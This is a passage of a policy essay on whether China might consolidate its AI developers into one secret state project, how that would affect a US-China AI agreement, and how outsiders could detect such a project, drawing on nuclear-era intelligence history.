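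This exaggerates the advantage, because Chinese developers are not independent of the state. The government can already forbid a company to do almost anything, but it doesn't know what companies train internally, since its registry covers only products for the public. Officials running a merged project would know this, and they could report an accident to Washington without waiting for a company to tell them about it.

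The diplomats might still know very little about the project. Zhou Enlai told only eight people the date of China's first nuclear test. If the AI project were kept similarly secret, a negotiator could make a false promise without knowing it.

A merger could also reduce the number of places to inspect. The three large sites in northern China have a combined 334,000 H100e, only about 13 percent of the estimated computing power inside the country. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one site holds 60 percent by August 2027, so inspectors could see most of the country's computing power by visiting it. But the other 40 percent would be about 3.3 million H100e, which is more than all of China has now.

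Inspectors have a harder time finding what a government has not declared. Before 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no violation. After the Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a complex they had been visiting.

A small undeclared site would be enough to break an agreement on AI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that speed. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, about 4 percent of the computing inside China, could therefore complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in

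10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That run would be five times as large as the biggest known Chinese ones. Even if mixed chips halved the cluster's efficiency, it would finish in two months. Annual inspections would be far too slow.

A better argument for a single project is the leaders' own exposure to the risk. Today the founders of private companies decide how carefully to test a model, and Xi can blame them if something goes wrong. He could not shift the blame for a project he had ordered himself. The Party also has a selfish reason to fear uncontrolled AI. According to VandeHei, its greatest worry is that AI will turn against the regime.

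But a leader who takes responsibility for a project may not hear the truth about it. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. The head of a prestigious AI project would have similar reasons to hide a dangerous test result.

National prestige might also make the project hard to stop. When a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, China denounced it as an attempt to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its own bomb a year later. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised it as a nuclear power, only in 1992, long after it had built an arsenal. Beijing would have a similar reason to refuse a freeze on AI while its project was behind, but it might accept one after catching up.

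A single Chinese project would harm an agreement most by closing off models that outsiders can now test. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, and British government testers have been able to compare Chinese models with American ones. If the best Chinese model were kept in a guarded laboratory and had a military role, American officials would have to rely on spies, satellites and Chinese assurances. They would fear cheating more, because a single order could put the whole project to work on a model the agreement forbids.

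China could avoid much of this by announcing the project and admitting inspectors. An open project would probably be easier to bargain with than a dozen competing companies, and a secret one harder. Secrecy is more likely, because a government that expected cyberattacks on its data centres would be reluctant to show foreigners where they were.

A merger in China would also not change the American side of the bargain, where private companies decide what to train. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, CNA's analysts doubted that he could deliver what he had promised Xi.

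### How outsiders could detect a hidden project

The earliest sign of a single project would probably be a chip shortage at other companies. If Huawei kept producing its best chips while ByteDance, Alibaba and the state telecom operators all complained of unfilled orders, the chips would have to be going somewhere else. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts might reveal a sudden shortage. But a production failure would look much the same from outside. Huawei may run out of foreign memory by the end of 2026, and its customers would then go short even if no project existed.

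Satellite images can show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment. A cluster of all Huawei's best chips for 2026, about 500,000 H100e, would need roughly 1,000 megawatts and be very difficult to hide. The hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would need only about 200 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. Images also do not show whether the machines are training a model, serving customers or idle. If the state took over existing sites, there might be no new construction to see.

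American intelligence ran into this problem with China's first bomb. In August 1964 analysts concluded from satellite photographs that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. But they thought a test that year was unlikely because they believed China did not have enough nuclear material. They did not know that the plant at Lanzhou was already producing highly enriched uranium. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

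A sudden gap in researchers' papers, code and conference talks can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because companies often keep their methods secret for commercial reasons and researchers drop out of view when they join a start-up. It would be more suspicious if several dozen senior people from rival companies fell silent within a few months and none of them turned up at a new employer. A careful project could avoid such a gap by letting its researchers keep publishing old results.

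Outsiders would soon notice if companies stopped releasing competitive models, but a pause could now have several innocent explanations. The draft export rules give developers a reason to withhold their models' weights, as Alibaba has done, and the loss of overseas computing could delay Moonshot's next major model. The state could also hide a project by letting each company keep selling a weaker model than the one it was building in secret.

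Official language is the easiest sign to follow and probably the least reliable. A target date for AGI, or a new commission with authority over the developers, would be strong evidence of a decision. But Xi has praised the concentration of resources for more than a decade, and China started the lithography project without announcing it in a public order. If Chinese officials start to say "superintelligence" after the September summit, they may only be using Trump's word out of politeness.

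Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one of them, provided they have different causes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden project, which is odds of 1:9. The leading companies then stop releasing open models, which the analyst considers 90 percent likely if there is a project and 45 percent likely if there is not. The odds double to 2:9, or an 18 percent chance. Then Huawei's chips disappear from the market, which the analyst considers 80 percent likely with a project and 10 percent likely without one. The odds rise eightfold to 16:9, or a 64 percent chance.

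That second step is correct only if the two events are independent when there is no project. A tighter American blockade could cause both by cutting off the companies' rented computing and Huawei's memory. In that case the analyst would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

### The cost of misjudging a rival

The Manhattan Project began partly because of an error of this kind. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists reasonably feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But by mid-1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort, and their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know this, and in February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The sinking killed 14 Norwegian civilians, although Germany was not close to building a bomb.

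In November 1944 an American scientific intelligence mission learned from papers found in Strasbourg how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan the following August. If a mistaken belief about China led Washington to merge its AI developers, better intelligence might likewise come too late to reverse the decision.

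Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. The shock helped persuade Harry Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

Trump's estimate of the American lead in AI could lead to a similar shock. If he believes the United States is two years ahead, he has little reason to offer concessions. If a Chinese model then appeared that was only six months behind the best American one, he might conclude that a secret project had closed the gap, even though private Chinese companies have been about that close all along.
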